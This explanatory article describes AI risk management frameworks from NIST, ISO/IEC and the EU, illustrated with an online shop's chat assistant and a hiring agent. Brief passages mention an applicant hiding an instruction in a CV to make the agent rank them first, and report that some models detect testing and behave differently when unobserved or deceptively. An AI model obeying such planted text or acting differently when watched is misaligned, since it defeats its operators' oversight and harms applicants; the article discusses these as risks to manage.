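# AI risk management frameworks from governments and standards bodies, and how they apply to foundation-model software

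## What is an AI risk management framework, and what software is at issue?

An AI risk management framework is a published method for finding, measuring and reducing the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) systems may cause. It lists outcomes an organisation should reach, such as making someone accountable for each system and ensuring that staff know how often it errs, but mostly lets the organisation decide how to reach them. Governments and standards bodies write the best-known frameworks, most of which are voluntary. One widely used framework is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce that does not regulate companies. Congress directed NIST in a 2020 law to write the framework. More than 240 organisations from industry,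 universities, civil society and government took part over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page.

NIST defines an AI system broadly, as any engineered or machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The definition covers spam filters as well as software built on a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data and used as the base for many different applications. It also covers *agents*, which are software in which a foundation model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, towards a goal. Most of the frameworks were finished before agents became common, which causes some of the difficulty in applying the frameworks.

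### Risk, control and residual risk

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. Those consequences may affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, so a company that counts only its own losses has not measured risk as NIST defines it.

A *control* is a specific measure that reduces a risk, such as a spending limit, an access rule or a human approval step. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines it more cautiously as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and a note adds that a control may not always have the effect its designers assumed. The EU's railway agency reprints the definition and note in a glossary entry, ERA's *Control*. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after treatment. According to the framework's opening chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), this risk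 directly affects users and others, so NIST wants providers to document it.

These terms belong to a cycle that is much older than AI. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), usually known as ISO 31000, is a guideline for any kind of organisation. It sets out the usual steps: identify the risk, analyse and evaluate it, treat it, then monitor the result. For example, an online shop could apply these steps to a chat assistant on its website that sometimes promises refunds the shop's policy rules out.

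To identify a risk, staff start with complaints and transcripts. They record the event (a false promise), who it hurts (the shop, and customers who return goods because they believed the promise) and the likely causes. The causes are hard to establish because nobody can tell from the model why it wrote a particular sentence. NIST lists this inscrutability among the obstacles to measuring AI risk, and warns that being unable to measure a risk properly does not show that it is high or low.

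To assess the risk, the shop draws 500 conversations at random and finds a false promise in ten of them, or 2%. At 20,000 conversations a month, that makes about 400 false promises. If each costs €60, the monthly loss is €24,000. Because the sample is small, the true number of false promises could plausibly be anywhere from about 200 to 700. The shop should also find out how often its human staff make the same mistake, since 2% is hard to judge without that baseline. Then it compares the estimated loss with its *risk tolerance*, the amount of risk it is ready to bear in pursuit of its objectives, say €5,000 a month.

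NIST tells organisations to follow the risk limits already set by law and their sector and, where none exist, to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. It sets its own limit only for extreme cases. Where severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk. Below that limit, two organisations can follow the same framework with equal care and accept losses that differ tenfold.

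To treat the risk, the shop could withdraw the assistant or forbid it to discuss refunds, but it chooses to add a control. A small conventional program scans each draft reply for a refund promise, looks up the order, and sends any reply that conflicts with the policy to a member of staff. The shop tests again, this time on 5,000 conversations, because a single error in 500 would still be compatible with a true rate of 1%. It finds ten errors, a rate of 0.2%. The residual risk is around 40 false promises and €2,400 a month, which is within the tolerance. The euro figure reflects little of the harm to customers, for some of whom €60 is a serious loss.

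Monitoring matters because the estimate can become outdated. If the shop shortens its returns period from 30 days to 14 three months later and nobody updates the checking program, the program will approve promises that the new policy forbids. A weekly count of disputed refunds would reveal the problem within days. Without that count, the shop would keep relying on the 0.2% estimate.

### Four kinds of document

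AI risk management frameworks differ in who writes them and in the consequences for organisations that ignore them.

A *voluntary framework* such as NIST's is not binding on its own. No inspector checks whether a company follows it, and NIST issues no certificates. However, Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, a comparison of three of the main instruments, observes that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline and that state law has drawn on it. A supplier that wants a government contract may therefore have to follow it in practice.

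Recognised standards bodies produce *standards* through negotiation. The main international forum for AI is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where national delegations agree the text. Many standards, including ISO 31000, offer only guidance. A *certifiable standard* contains requirements that an auditor can check. SC 42's best-known example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It covers an organisation's *management system* for AI, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to run and improve its AI activities. Adoption is voluntary, but a company that passes the audit receives a certificate it can show customers.

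The European Union combines binding law with voluntary standards. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that a standards body writes at the request of the European Commission and whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts these standards for AI. Companies may prove in other ways that they comply with the law, but meeting a harmonised standard gives them a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities take the product to satisfy the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

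*Law* binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they have adopted a framework. The leading example is the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024 and in force since that August. Its duties apply in stages, and authorities can fine those who breach them.

Dhiman argues persuasively that these four frameworks differ in what they cover, not just in how strict they are. The AI Act regulates particular systems and the parties who supply or use them. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation, and the NIST framework concerns the activity of managing risk across a system's life. A well-run organisation can therefore hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still put an unlawful product on the market.

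Even the word "risk" means different things in different frameworks. Under the NIST framework, users estimate risk in context, as the shop did with its refunds. Under the AI Act, a system's category depends largely on whether its intended purpose is on a list that legislators drew up in advance. Employment is on the list of high-risk areas, so software that selects job applicants can be classed as high-risk even if it makes few errors. Dhiman complains that *crosswalks*, the tables that match the provisions of one document to those of another, tend to hide such differences.

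### Who makes the software, who runs it and whom it affects

The running example is a company that rents access to a foundation model from the firm that trained it. The company uses the model to build an agent that reads job applications, queries the company's human resources (HR) database and ranks the candidates. The agent then sends the invitations and rejections itself.

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To use one, the company writes instructions that accompany every request, such as the criteria for the job and the tone of the letters. It also provides data, which here means records from the HR system and the applications themselves. Finally, it gives the model a list of tools, with a short description of what each one does and what information it requires.

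The agent then works in a loop. The model produces a request in a fixed format, for example for the employment record of a former intern who has applied for a permanent post. Ordinary software on the company's side reads the request, runs the query and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another request, and so on until the ranking is complete and the letters have gone out. The company's software performs every action, and the model has no direct access to the database or the mail server. The company can therefore place a control between the model's request and its execution, such as a rule that blocks certain queries or a recruiter who must approve each rejection.

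The firm that trained the model is usually called its *developer*, and whoever puts a system to use is called the *deployer*. The hiring company is both the developer and the deployer of the agent. EU law also uses the term *provider* for whoever places a system on the market under its own name.

| | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The training data, the model's internal parameters and its own test results; the text that passes through its service, as far as the contract allows | How the model behaves in general, the terms of use, and when an old version goes out of service |
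| Hiring company | Its instructions, tools and HR records; logs of each request and action; who got an interview | All of its own additions; which model it rents; how much a human must approve; whether the agent runs at all |
| Applicant | The application, the letter that comes back, and whatever notice or explanation the company gives | The wording of the application; after a rejection, little beyond a complaint or a legal claim |

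No row of the table covers the whole system. NIST observes that developers of an AI system often do not know how others may use it, and that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never perceived. The developer in the example may have tested its model thoroughly for dangerous chemistry advice but not tested whether it ranks people with career breaks lower. The hiring company can run that test, but if the result is bad, it cannot inspect the training data for the reason and may be unable to retrain the model. It can rewrite its instructions to the model, withhold employment dates, or rent a different model.

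Developers also replace model versions, which leaves a company with test results for software it no longer runs. A company can avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has released, and running it on its own machines. It then controls the version and can retrain the model, but it usually has no access to the training data, and the developer can no longer observe how the model behaves in use.

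Applicants are in the weakest position because they do not operate the agent, may not know it exists, and are harmed most by a wrongful rejection. NIST cautions that the people a system may harm are not always its direct users, which is a reason not to rely on user feedback to find errors. Applicants can still influence the model through what they write. An applicant could hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to rank them first, which is a *prompt injection* if the model wrongly treats it as an instruction.

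NIST says everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system. That is a reasonable principle, but it leaves contracts and laws to settle which party should have tested for the career breaks.

### "Super intelligence" in US federal documents

Recent American guidance may call the same technology "super intelligence" or "SI". On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In June, an earlier executive order still used the old terms (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

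The official reason for the new name, according to passages of the order quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" arose and do more than imitate human thinking. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump proposed the name at the UN General Assembly about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" received 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

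The change is in vocabulary, since the order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever the existing federal statute already defines as artificial intelligence. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the order applies to correspondence, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, while existing regulations and contracts can stay as they are. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose legislative language for defining the new term and possibly changing the statutes.

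The federal term "SI" can mislead because in the technology industry "superintelligence", usually one word, means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. In a federal document, "SI systems" is a broader term that covers both the hiring agent and the spam filter.

NIST has adopted the new wording in part. Its centre for testing commercial models, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about "SI-driven uplift", meaning the added ability a system gives its user. The risk management framework still has "AI" in its title, but NIST is revising it, and a new edition would presumably follow the order. Usage elsewhere is mixed. Giella found both terms on several federal departments' websites, in one case on the same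 page, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep "artificial intelligence".

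## What does the NIST AI Risk Management Framework ask organisations to do?

The NIST framework has two parts. The first discusses what AI risk is and what makes a system trustworthy. The second, called the Core, lists the outcomes an organisation should reach. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups these outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each function has numbered categories, and each category has subcategories that state the outcomes. Govern has 6 categories and 19 subcategories, Map has 5 and 18, Measure has 4 and 22, and Manage has 4 and 13, for a total of 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

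NIST does not expect every organisation to use all 72 subcategories, and a small company may pick only those that matter to it. The order is also flexible, though NIST expects most users to start with Govern, move on to Map, and then keep returning to all four functions as the system and its surroundings change. NIST also publishes the Playbook, a voluntary online companion that it describes as "a more detailed how-to" for reaching the Core's outcomes.

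### The four functions

The Govern function covers the whole organisation. The organisation starts from the laws that apply to it, its existing policies and how much risk its leaders will accept. It then decides who is responsible for what, trains those people, and sets rules for how closely to examine each system. It also plans for failures in products it buys. The resulting records include written policies, a description of roles and an inventory of AI systems.

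Under Govern 1.6, the organisation has a way to inventory its AI systems and gives that work resources in line with its risk priorities. The inventory matters because a company cannot assess a system it does not know about, and an employee can connect a rented foundation model to company data in an afternoon. Govern 2.3 makes executives responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. In the hiring example, the head of the company could not leave decisions about the risk of wrongful rejections to the engineer who built the agent.

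In the Map function, staff examine one system in its setting. They use information about the system's purpose, its users, the people it may affect, the relevant laws, and whatever the company can learn from earlier uses and public incident reports. They describe the purpose and the limits of the system's knowledge, list its components, including those from other firms, and estimate the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm. The resulting document describes the context and expected impacts, and should be good enough for a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system.

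Under Map 3.5, the organisation has to define, assess and document its process for human oversight. If the hiring company requires a recruiter to approve every rejection, it has defined a process. But to assess it, the company would also have to find out whether recruiters catch bad rejections, for instance by planting known errors among the agent's recommendations and counting how many the recruiters approve.

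Under the Measure function, an organisation tests the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant. NIST asks for tests before deployment and regularly during operation, involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system. The organisation records its test sets, metrics and results, along with their uncertainty. Under Measure 1.1, it also records which risks it will not or cannot measure. That list may be the most useful record for an auditor, because it shows where the organisation has no evidence.

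The most substantial subcategory is probably Measure 2.6, on safety. It has several parts:

- The organisation regularly evaluates the system for the safety risks it identified under Map.
- Before deployment it demonstrates that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance.
- It shows that the system can fail safely, particularly in situations beyond the limits of its knowledge.
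- Its metrics cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the speed of response to failures.

If the HR database is unavailable, the hiring agent could fail safely by stopping and passing the applications to a recruiter. It would fail unsafely if it ranked the candidates on half their records and sent the letters anyway.

In the Manage function, the company decides how to respond to the measured risks with the staff and money available. It determines whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead, ranks the risks, and chooses to reduce, transfer, avoid or accept each one. Under Manage 2.1, it also considers alternatives that do not use AI, a step that is easy to skip once a project has a budget. The company documents this work in a risk treatment plan, a monitoring plan, an incident log and a statement of residual risk for buyers and users.

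That last record covers residual risk, which NIST defines inconsistently. The framework's first part defines it as the risk that remains after treatment, but Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". A company could read the second definition as covering only the risks it did not treat. The online shop would then leave its 40 remaining false refund promises a month out of the record, because it had treated that risk. The first definition is better because it includes them.

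Under Manage 2.4, an organisation needs a working mechanism to replace, disconnect or deactivate a system whose behaviour does not match its intended use, and the people responsible must understand that this is their job. With an agent, the mechanism can be simple because the company's own software carries out every action. Withdrawing the agent's access to the mail server stops it from sending letters, even if the model keeps producing text.

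### Trustworthiness and its conflicts

Measure 2 asks for an evaluation of each system against the characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST names seven:

- *Valid and reliable*: there is objective evidence that the system works for its intended use, and it keeps working over time.
- *Safe*: under defined conditions it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.
- *Secure and resilient*: it resists unauthorised access and use, and withstands or recovers from unexpected events.
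- *Accountable and transparent*: people can get information about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for the outcomes.
- *Explainable and interpretable*: people can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means in context.
- *Privacy-enhanced*: the design protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data.
- *Fair, with harmful bias managed*: the organisation deals with discrimination, including the kind that arises without any prejudiced intent.

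NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. Accountability and transparency affect all the others because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair.

The characteristics can conflict. NIST mentions the choice between a more accurate model and one that people can interpret. It also notes that techniques for protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, which may affect fairness. The hiring company would face a similar problem if it checked whether its agent ranks candidates from ethnic minorities lower. It would need to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants, which a strict privacy policy would prohibit it from collecting.

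NIST gives no ranking or formula for such cases. Organisations can measure whether a conflict exists and how large it is, but the choice depends on the values at stake, and NIST wants them to choose openly and be able to justify their decision. The hiring company might ask applicants to volunteer the information, store it separately from their applications and use it only for testing. Another company might refuse to collect it and accept a weaker test for bias. Both could follow the framework, provided they record the decision and the reasons. NIST does rule out neglecting one characteristic to excel in another. It says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics, and calls a highly secure but unfair system undesirable.

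### Why there is no risk tolerance and no pass mark

NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance because the acceptable level of risk depends on the application and changes with policies and social norms. A 2% error rate may be tolerable in a program that suggests songs and disastrous in one that calculates drug doses. No single limit would suit both, and a list of limits for particular uses would soon be out of date.

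The organisation determines and documents its risk tolerance under Map 1.5, and compares the remaining risk with that limit under Measure 2.6. A company that works in the usual order therefore sets its limit before it sees the test results. It can change the limit later, but the record will show the change. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance. This limitation is larger than it looks, because it is hard to say what rate of wrongful rejections a hiring company should accept, and harder still to set a limit for harms that nobody has measured.

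The framework sets no minimum number of subcategories for an organisation to complete and awards no grade. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". NIST did consider something closer to a grade in an early concept paper, open for comment until January 2022, which proposed a structure of Core, Profiles and Tiers. NIST's cybersecurity framework uses tiers to describe how rigorous an organisation's practices are. Version 1.0 of the AI framework kept the Core and the profiles but has no tiers.

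An organisation using the framework can write a *current profile*, which describes how it manages AI risk today, and a *target profile*, which describes the outcomes it wants. The differences between the two give it a list of work to plan and budget for. The profiles are little help to an outsider who wants to compare two companies, since each company chooses its own target.

### The Generative AI Profile

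NIST also uses the word *profile* for a version of the framework adapted to one technology, sector or use. The best-known example is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, published in July 2024. It covers foundation models that generate text, images, code and other content, and describes twelve risks that these models create or make worse.

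| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a system presents confidently, often called "hallucination" |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Easier production of threats and incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks, unauthorised use or re-identification of personal data |
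| Environmental impacts | Damage to ecosystems from the computing that models require |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust in a system, unwarranted aversion to it, or emotional attachment |
| Information integrity | Easier production and spread of falsehoods, including organised disinformation |
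| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Easier production of abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from other firms that nobody has traced or properly vetted |

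Some of these risks are familiar from older software, but homogenisation is less so. If many employers use the same model to screen candidates, a candidate it wrongly ranks low may be rejected by all of them. NIST calls this an *algorithmic monoculture*. No employer can detect it from its own results, because each sees only its own applicants.

NIST limited the list to risks for which it had empirical evidence in 2024 and left out more speculative ones. Some of that evidence is now outdated. On biological weapons, NIST relied on studies in which language models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offered. Developers have since replaced those models with far more capable ones, so a company should not rely on that finding today.

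Most of the Profile consists of suggested actions, of which there are more than 200, according to the online summary *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. Each action has an identifier that shows which part of the Core it belongs to. In GV-1.6-003, "GV" stands for Govern, "1.6" is the subcategory on inventories, and "003" marks the third action under it. Govern 1.6 covers only a mechanism for listing AI systems, while this action suggests that an entry could include where the data came from, known faults, who oversees the system, any special rights in the data, and which foundation model the system uses, with its version and type of access. The Profile links the action to five of the twelve risks, including data privacy and value chain.

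When a developer announces that it will retire a model version, a company whose inventory records the version behind each system can find every affected system in minutes and schedule new tests. A company that recorded only "recruitment assistant, HR department" has satisfied a minimal reading of Govern 1.6 but still has to ask staff which systems are affected.

The Profile covers only part of the Core. NIST's working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, disclosing incidents and tracing where content came from. The suggested actions skip from Govern 2.1 to Govern 3.2, for example. One action under Govern 2.1 concerns the skills and training of people who respond to incidents, but the Profile adds nothing to the subcategories on general staff training and executive responsibility, so users have to consult the general framework for those. NIST also leaves each organisation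 to work out which actions suit a developer and which suit a deployer. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) cautioned that the actions are wide-ranging and may require experience in governance, system design and testing. A thirty-person firm that rents a model probably cannot hire for all three, although a bank can.

### Revisions and new drafts

NIST planned to formally review the framework by 2028, but is revising it earlier for political reasons. The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) listed the revised framework as future work in slides dated 27 March 2026, and states above the online text of version 1.0 that the revision is in progress. Version 1.0 remains the text to use until the revision is published.

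The instruction will probably change only a few parts of the Core. Obvious candidates are Govern 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and Map 1.2, which asks for teams that reflect demographic diversity. Measure 2.12, on the environmental impact of training and managing models, may also be removed, although it does not mention climate change by name. The Core's tables never use the word "misinformation", but the Generative AI Profile does in its description of the information integrity risk. The instruction does not explicitly mention bias or fairness, so the future of Measure 2.11, on evaluating both, is uncertain. Companies that test for discrimination have legal reasons to continue even if it is removed.

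NIST is also extending the framework to critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), published on 7 April, announced a profile to help operators choose risk management practices and tell suppliers what they require. Its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own, within limits the operator has tested, and autonomous vehicles with backup safety systems.

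The note also shows why a separate profile makes sense. Sheh and Stanley list deterministic behaviour among the sector's needs, meaning the same input should always produce the same response. Foundation models usually do not work that way. One solution, from their example of robots and vehicles, is to put a conventional fail-safe controller around the AI system. The controller keeps the equipment within fixed limits even if the model proposes an unexpected action. NIST has not yet published the profile and has invited operators and suppliers to help shape it.

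Another draft covers testing, for which the Core states outcomes but gives few methods. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the finished assessment, the system goes through a series of tests, each of which produces data on something the organisation wants to know. The method is meant for many kinds of AI, including agents. NIST published the draft on 7 August and took comments until 6 October 2026.

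Tests before release can only show so much, and a report from March 2026, known as AI 800-4, examines what happens afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the material into six kinds of monitoring:

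- *functionality*: whether the system still works as intended
- *operations*: whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure
- *human factors*: whether people find the system transparent and of high quality
- *security*: whether it withstands attacks and misuse
- *compliance*: whether it follows the relevant rules
- *large-scale impacts*: whether it benefits people more widely

Rao and colleagues give several reasons why good test results may not last. Laboratory tests leave out much of what real users do, the same input can produce different outputs, and some models can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently when they are not. The hiring agent could pass every test in March and make mistakes in June because applicants have started writing their CVs differently.

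According to the report, there are few settled methods for monitoring deployed AI systems. The difficulties include detecting gradual changes in performance, collecting logs from systems spread over many machines, and recognising deceptive behaviour by a model. In its announcement of the report, NIST (2026) also listed how often to monitor as an open question. The report compiles problems and expert opinion but does not test any solutions, so a company cannot use it to choose a monitoring tool. It does show that specialists do not yet know how to reliably carry out the monitoring in operation that Measure 2.4 calls for.

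Incident response is a related gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a 2 November bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists updated response guidelines as future work. It also identifies the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as still unclear.

### Is the framework too general to be useful?

One criticism of the Core is that an outsider can check very little of it. Of the 72 subcategories, 37 call for the organisation to document something, including 15 of the 18 under Map. An auditor can confirm that the documents exist, but the framework offers no common measure for judging their quality. Even the demonstration of safety called for in Measure 2.6 is assessed against a risk tolerance that the organisation chose.

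NIST wanted one framework for any AI technology, in any sector and under any legal system, so it chose to offer a catalogue of outcomes and approaches instead of "one-size-fits-all requirements". Precise rules would have suited some users badly. For example, a rule that a person must approve every output makes sense for rejection letters but not for a spam filter. Precise rules written in January 2023 would also have been designed for the systems of that time, whereas an instruction to define and assess human oversight still applies to an AI agent that sends letters itself.

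That is a good reason to leave thresholds open, since only someone who knows the use can set them sensibly, but a weaker reason to leave methods open. Estimating an error rate, or testing whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in a CV, does not differ enough between companies that each should have to invent its own procedure. Demand for more detail comes from several sources. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the monitoring workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, and Sheh and Stanley asked infrastructure operators where they lack "practical, actionable guidance".

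Industry has made a similar request about a separate testing standard, which NIST has outlined and intends to develop and submit to a standards body. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) argued for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose models. Developers of such models support the forum, a non-profit, so it has an interest in what the guidance says, but it is right that detail is needed. NIST's new testing method only partly meets that need. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own evaluations, which again leaves much of the design to them.

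Other documents can add the detail the framework lacks. The US Treasury has adapted it for financial firms, some state laws attach legal consequences to following it, and NIST is preparing separate guidance on agents. A buyer can also set its own precise requirements without waiting for these. Measure 3.3, for example, calls for a process through which affected people can report problems and appeal outcomes. The hiring company could require its software supplier to pass every applicant's appeal to a recruiter within two working days and to report each month how many appeals succeeded, and an auditor could check both.

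## What do the ISO/IEC standards require, and what does a certificate show?

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has to meet every requirement in the standard's main clauses, whereas users of the NIST framework may choose the outcomes that matter to them. The two documents cover many of the same topics, and NIST has published a crosswalk between them.

The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products with AI in them. Both the developer of a foundation model and the company with the hiring agent could therefore seek a certificate. CEN approved it unchanged as a European standard on 13 March 2026, and standards bodies in 34 countries had to adopt it by September. It is still not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so it gives no presumption of conformity.

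### The seven clauses of requirements

Clauses 1 to 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 cover its scope, references and definitions, and clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements. ISO uses the same clause numbers and titles in its management standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing audits and records to AI. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, the draft of the European edition, reproduces ISO's wording.

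Clause 4 is about *context*. The organisation must work out what affects its use of AI, such as laws, contracts and the intended purpose of each system, and determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. It must also determine its role as a producer, provider or user. It lists the people and bodies with an interest in its AI systems, decides which of their requirements the management system will address, and then sets the management system's boundaries.

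Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities. The policy must include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Someone must also report to top management on how well that system performs.

Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the risk management requirements. The organisation must set criteria for which risks are acceptable. It then identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and their consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and compares the results with those criteria. The method has to give consistent results when repeated, so two recruiters assessing the risk of wrongful rejections should not reach opposite conclusions. The organisation then chooses its controls and writes a treatment plan. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

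Like NIST, ISO lets each organisation set its own criteria. An auditor can therefore check whether the hiring company set a limit for wrongful rejections and applied it, but not whether the limit is low enough.

Clause 7, on support, covers staff, competence, awareness, communication and document control. In the hiring company, the recruiters who approve rejections would need training in the agent's typical errors. Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out what it planned under clause 6, including new assessments over time. Clause 9, on evaluation, requires monitoring, internal audits and management reviews.

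Clause 10, on *improvement*, deals with failures to meet a requirement, which ISO calls nonconformities. Suppose a recruiter is on holiday and the agent sends 60 rejections that nobody has approved. Reviewing the 60 applications would repair the damage, but ISO defines a *corrective action* as one that eliminates the cause and prevents a recurrence. The company would also have to change its software to hold every rejection until a recruiter approves it.

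### The annex of controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine groups, numbered A.2 to A.10. The certification body ISOQAR describes most of them in plain English in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a worksheet for companies preparing for an audit.

| Group | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | An AI policy that fits the organisation's other policies; regular reviews |
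| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Defined roles; a confidential way for staff to report concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Records of the data, tools, computing power and skills behind each system |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assessment of effects on individuals, groups and society |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Tests and release criteria; monitoring; event logs |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Records of where data came from; quality checks; preparation |
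| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Instructions for users; a way for outsiders to report harm; incident notices |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Rules for responsible use; human oversight |
| A.10 Suppliers and customers | 3 | A written division of responsibilities |

Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Annex C lists possible objectives and sources of risk. Dhiman notes that the sources of risk include model drift and lack of explainability. Annex D covers the use of the standard in different sectors.

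An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls. It first decides which controls its own risks call for, then compares them with Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked any, and adds others if Annex A is not enough. It records these decisions in a *statement of applicability*, which lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An organisation may exclude a control if its risk assessment shows no need for it and no law or other outside requirement makes it mandatory. It can also exclude a control for one AI system and keep it for the rest.

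The justifications deserve as much attention as the list. The hiring company might leave out control A.7.6, on preparing data, because it does not train the model. An auditor could fairly object that the agent ranks people using HR records, and that a missing entry could lower a candidate's rank. ISOQAR mentions missing data as a reason for this control.

Even the controls a company includes leave many decisions to the company. A.6.2.8 covers logging events while the system runs, and ISOQAR's examples are times of use, data inputs, and outputs outside the expected range. Those would suit a program that scores applications. A company using an agent also needs a record of every query the agent ran and every letter it sent, and would have to specify this itself. On testing, under A.6.2.4, ISOQAR writes that an organisation whose system fails its criteria should reassess the intended use, adjust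 the performance standards and mitigate the effects. Adjusting the standards can be legitimate if they were unrealistic, but it also allows a company under pressure to pass a failing system by lowering its own criteria.

### Guidance on risk and impact assessment

ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what a risk assessment must achieve but gives little guidance on how to do one. ISO/IEC 23894 provides that guidance. Dhiman traces it directly to ISO 31000, whose general approach to risk it adapts for AI. It also helps organisations decide how much risk they are willing to take. It contains no requirements that an auditor could certify, and companies can use another method, such as NIST's.

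ISO/IEC 42005 covers the *AI system impact assessment*, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires in addition to the risk assessment. The two overlap, but in a risk assessment the organisation looks for whatever could help or hinder its own AI objectives, while in an impact assessment it looks at what the system could do to individuals and societies. In its risk assessment, the hiring company might record that wrongful rejections could lead to lawsuits and unfilled posts. In its impact assessment, it would examine which applicants the agent rejects wrongly, whether they include parents returning to work, and how missing out on the job affects them.

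ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* gives guidance on how and when to do the assessment, at which stages of a system's life, and how to document it. The final draft covers actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts, measures to address harms and benefits, and a taxonomy of both. Annexes explain how to use the document with ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894.

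The law firm CMS, writing in *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, lists design, deployment and significant changes as the points at which to assess a system's impact, and gives changes in use, data or legal context as examples. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever someone proposes or makes a significant change, according to *AI system impact assessment*, a paraphrase of clause 8.4 by the software vendor Cyberday. The hiring company should therefore specify in advance that a new version of the foundation model counts as a significant change. Otherwise, a new version could change how the agent ranks people, and no assessment would be required until the next scheduled one.

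### Who may certify

ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A *certification body*, usually a private company, audits the organisation and decides whether to certify it. An *accreditation body*, such as UKAS in Britain or COFRAC in France, assesses whether the certification body is competent and impartial. A buyer should check that the certification body is accredited, because otherwise nobody independent has examined the auditor.

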